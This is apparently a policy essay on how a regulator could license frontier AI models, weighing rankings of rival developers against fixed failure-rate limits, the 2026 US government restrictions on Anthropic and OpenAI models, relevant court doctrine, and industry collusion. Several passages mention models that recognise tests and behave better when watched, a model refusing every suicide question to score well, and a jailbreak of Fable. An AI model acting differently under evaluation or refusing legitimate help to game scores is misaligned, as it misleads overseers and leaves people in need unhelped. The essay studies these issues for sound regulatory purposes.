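Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but a developer that can take the test repeatedly may still get a good score by luck. Suppose A makes twenty versions of its model, all with a true rate of 1.6 failures per 1,000 runs, and tests each in 10,000 runs. The average version will have 16 failures, but the luckiest will typically have about 9, the number expected from B. The regulator should therefore allow one official attempt per model, or retest the winner with new questions.

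A model may also have a low failure rate because it refuses questions it should answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that rewards refusals but would not help people in crisis. Anthropic also warns that results can change with the order of the answer options.

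Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, in documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's cheating test. Its behaviour may really be better, but the score alone can't establish that.

This error won't cancel out if some models recognise tests more often than others. Suppose A never recognises a test, while B recognises half of them and never fails those. B's measured rate of 0.9 then corresponds to 1.8 in ordinary use, which is worse than A's 1.6. More runs would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The regulator would have to make the tests look like ordinary work and check the results against incidents among users.

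### Judging one developer's risk directly

The alternative is to assess a developer's risk without comparing it to a rival's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts this. Its part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

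METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

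The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. After seeing unpublished examples in that version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason for a regulator to insist on seeing such material.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

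The finding of "low" risk is rough, and METR wasn't confident in the method behind it. But it answers the question a regulator has to decide, unlike Anthropic's first place in the index. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the finding may be out of date within months, so it can't support a two-year renewal without new checks on each major model.

Rankings and absolute assessments both rely on expert judgment, and there is some evidence about how reliable that is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November, two newer models scored near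 chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

These figures are about research proposals rather than safety cases, so they only hint that a regulator shouldn't leave close calls to one expert, let alone to an AI model. If seven experts each had a 77% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 95% of the time. Experts with similar training will make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

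### What a regulator would need in order to rank A and B

The regulator would have to put A's and B's models through the same tests, with the same tools and time limits, using the versions that users get. It should run the tests itself or hire an independent tester. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's, especially on tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each developer should therefore be able to use practice questions before the official run to check that its model works properly in the test environment.

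The regulator should also require the same access from both developers. If A lets the regulator read its model's reasoning and B doesn't, the regulator will probably find more failures in A's model, and A will be at a disadvantage for being open. As with a fixed standard, the regulator should keep its test questions hidden and replace them often, and it should publish the uncertainty along with the results.

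Suppose the regulator does all this and finds 64 failures for A's model and 36 for B's in 40,000 runs each. It can be fairly confident that B's model is safer on this test, but the 95% range for the ratio between their failure rates runs from about 1.2 to 2.7. If the regulator could refuse A only when B's model was three times as safe, A would keep its permission, because the whole range is below three. If the required factor were 1.5, which falls within the range, the result would be inconclusive even after 80,000 runs in total. B's own rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2 failures per 1,000 runs, so a benchmark of exactly 0.9 would be more precise than the evidence behind it.

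## Favouritism, collusion and review by the courts

When test results don't settle which developer is safer, officials have to decide, and the loser will suspect them of preferring its rival for reasons other than safety. Under a fixed standard, officials can favour A by reading a weak safety case generously, but they can't renew its permission at a rate of 2.5 without visibly breaking the limit of 2.0. In a ranking, they also choose which rivals count, how far to believe C's promise and how to weigh different kinds of failure, so an official who wanted a particular winner could usually find respectable reasons for choosing it.

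In 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models within a fortnight without publishing any criteria. These restrictions are the best available evidence of how officials behave when deciding which frontier models may reach the public, although they weren't renewal decisions.

### The interventions of 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

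According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order was an export control that gave no specific reasons. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release anything new.

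Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models. A competitor's warning may be sound, but a regulator that acts on one should disclose the source and let the accused company test the claim.

By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the first such request to an American company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making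 it the default.

Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future model releases.

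On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The public got the model the next day.

The June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for such reviews. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and presented it to more than ten companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. According to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the framework covers only closed models, which would leave out a freely downloadable one like D's. The government keeps the threshold for review secret, and three senior officials share the work, with no single office in charge.

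Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and the basis for the Anthropic order. In September, more than 25 groups from left and right asked it to publish its framework for testing AI models. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and doesn't seem to have appeared since.

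### Whether the government was licensing models

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decided what standard the models must meet, who could have early access and when the public could have access, and Congress had authorised none of this. On this view, OpenAI's consent means little, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

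The administration says companies decide for themselves. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that tests and meetings are voluntary, and that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

The White House is formally right about OpenAI's case, since no known order compelled the company to wait. But the Center better describes how the system worked. Lutnick used the word "approve", and OpenAI said publicly that the government had given it a green light, according to Fortune (2026).

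The Center mainly fears favouritism. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It also warns that a president could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. It points to the administration's existing legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a "supply chain risk". It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

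The events of June don't prove favouritism. The public lost Fable for about 19 days, while OpenAI's full launch was delayed by 13 days. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request, and Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. But officials also believed they had found a hole in Fable's safeguards, which could justify harsher treatment. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing the standard and the test results for both companies' models. Publishing the standard and results would also have protected the officials, if they acted fairly.

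### What American law requires of a licensing decision

A court would first ask whether Congress had given the regulator the power to license models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authority over frontier models in general.

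The Commerce Department avoided much of the court review in June by using export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's usual authority for such controls, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statutory review for arbitrariness. A company that thought such an order unfair would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims. An AI licensing law should therefore bar officials from using export controls to get around its procedure.

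Free-speech law may also apply, because a licence that someone needs before publishing is a prior restraint, a limit on speech imposed in advance. For licensing schemes that restrict speech, Mark and Scher list four safeguards:

- The standards for approval must be clear.
- The decision must be prompt.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

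Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect protection for text that people produce with a model. In the nearest case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged an export licensing rule for encryption software. A trial court agreed that the code was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent.

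How a court reviews the criteria may depend on what the regulator tests. A court might treat a limit on computer break-ins as a rule about conduct. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without proof that an attack was imminent.

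Even without a speech claim, courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* ruling, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an implausible explanation. The FCC lost *Bechtel* on this ground.

The Constitution also requires equal treatment, though this rarely helps a company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before connecting her water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue because she alleged that the difference had no rational basis. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 is the same kind of argument. But the government could answer that the jailbreak gave users a more capable model than GPT-5.5, and a court would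 probably accept that as a rational basis.

Due process, the right to fair procedure, may not protect a developer seeking renewal. David Roth taught at a state university on a one-year contract, and the university gave no reason for declining to renew it. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that Roth had no right to a reason or a hearing, because the contract promised nothing beyond the year. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that lapse, so that developers don't acquire an indefinite entitlement. This is convenient for the government, but it would remove a check on favouritism when officials decide which developers stay in the market. A legislature can restore the check by requiring the regulator to renew the licence of any developer that meets the standard. The regulator could still act before a hearing in an emergency, as courts have allowed officials to do with diseased food.

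### Which checks suffer when the regulator ranks rivals

| Check | Fixed standard | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A limit for each kind of harm | Also weights, margins and rules on which rivals count |
| Reasons | Why A passed or failed | Why A did worse than each rival that beat it |
| Right to reply | A needs its own results | A also needs B's results |
| Prompt decision | The regulator can decide once A's file is complete | The regulator has to wait for every rival's file |
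| Burden on the government | It has to show that A failed | A can lose although nobody has shown its model to be unsafe |
| Correcting an error | The regulator reconsiders A | The regulator may have to take back B's permission |

The right to reply causes the most practical trouble. A can't properly dispute B's rate of 0.9 without seeing B's test results and incident reports. B will regard these as trade secrets, and they could help attackers. The regulator could let A's lawyers and outside experts read them under a confidentiality order, but that would slow the case.

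The burden of proof is the hardest of these checks to reconcile with a ranking. If models count as speech, "B is better" is a poor reason to refuse to renew A's permission when both could operate. The Supreme Court has tolerated more control over broadcasters partly because frequencies are scarce. An AI regulator would lack that justification unless there were a good reason to limit the number of permissions. Ranking also weakens A's claim to a hearing under *Roth*, since a developer competing for renewal isn't entitled to it.

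A ranking makes the equal treatment check easier for the regulator to satisfy, and so less useful to A, because two developers always differ in some way that could explain the result. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a public employee bring a claim like Olech's, reasoning that some decisions inherently depend on individual, subjective assessments. A ranking based on expert judgment might get the same deference. Under a fixed limit, A could show that the regulator had renewed another developer with a worse rate.

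### When established companies write the standard

A fixed standard leaves officials less room for favouritism in deciding cases, but companies can still bias the standard while officials are drafting it. A and B might propose that every applicant submit two years of incident reports, which sounds prudent but would exclude C. They might also support a testing programme costing $50 million, which is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 50% for one that earns $100 million.

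This has happened with private safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court described how makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring blocked a plastic rival. An association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code, which many American governments adopt as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The plastic pipes may have had real safety problems, but a vote swung by recruited members could not show whether they did.

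AI companies are already promoting rules that suit them. According to 高, OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt nationally, while Google favours an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which back freely downloadable models, warn that early restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. These views may be sincere, but a regulator should notice who gains from each. The August briefings gave the largest companies a further advantage. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that anyone left out would have to decide whether to join the review programme without having read its rules.

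Some of the legal advice to regulators would make capture easier. Mark and Scher suggest modelling content tests on industry standards to help show a court that the rules are narrow. They also want Congress to exempt the regulator from the usual public comment and White House review. The ordinary process can take about eight months (90 days of review, 60 of public comment and 90 more of review), and a developer might release two models in that time. But outsiders use the comment period to object to rules that insiders helped to draft. Congress could save most of that time by dropping both reviews and keeping a 30-day comment period, and the regulator could publish a record of its meetings with companies.

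A biased standard is still easier to challenge than a biased ranking, since everyone can read it and one successful challenge corrects it for all applicants. Bias is more dangerous when it makes the standard too lenient, because no company will go to court to have its own limit tightened. Citizens' groups and outside researchers therefore also need the right to challenge a standard.

### Hiding findings and holding back together

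Suppose A discovers a weakness that causes 0.3 severe failures per 1,000 runs in its own model and the same number in B's. If A fixes its own model without telling B, A's rate falls to 1.3 and B's stays at 0.9. If A also tells B, B's rate falls to 0.6.

In a contest, A loses the advantage it has just gained if it shares its finding with B. Under a benchmark set at the best developer's rate, sharing the finding would tighten A's target from 0.9 to 0.6. Under a fixed limit of 2.0, A keeps its permission either way, although it may still want a safer product than B's for commercial reasons. The regulator can reduce the incentive to hide findings by requiring developers to report serious flaws and passing the reports on to rivals. It can also give a developer time to fix a flaw it has reported before counting the resulting failures against it.

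A benchmark also gives rivals a reason to hold back safety improvements together. Suppose A and B both know of a safeguard that would halve their failure rates but cost each $200 million a year. If B adopts it, the next limit could fall to 0.45, whereas if neither does, the limit stays at 0.9 and both save the money. They may not need to discuss it, because with so few developers each can see what the other has released.

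In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning. At regular technical meetings, the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The cars were subject to a fixed emissions limit, so fixed standards don't prevent such deals. Under a comparative standard, the same deal would also have kept the legal limit loose. Daimler escaped a fine because it was the first to tell the Commission about the collusion, and an AI regulator could offer developers the same immunity.

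### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Agreements among AI developers to be more careful can also break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press.

Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A private deal to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

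Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is probably enough to let companies share reports of flaws and testing methods, which makes products safer without limiting what anyone sells. It should warn companies against discussing release dates, prices or how much each plans to spend on safety, since the carmakers' meetings were also technical. An agreement to pause would need more than guidance because it would restrict supply.

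On 29 September, eleven days after the suit, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
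- An independent committee of the board oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Executives from Microsoft and other companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies set their January deadline for minimum standards and agreed to aim for a board review of compliance by the same deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

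Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, is one of the task force's leaders. His role doesn't protect the companies from private suits, though they may find it reassuring. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

The accord may also influence binding law. Illinois expects developers' frameworks to take industry consensus into account. If the six companies' minimum standards become that consensus, those companies will have helped write part of the test that Illinois applies to them and their smaller rivals.

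The meetings are still worth having, because these companies know more than anyone about how their safeguards fail. A regulator should chair them, invite independent testers and newcomers like C, and publish the minutes with dangerous details removed. It should then set the safety limit itself, so that the companies don't need to agree among themselves on how safe to be.
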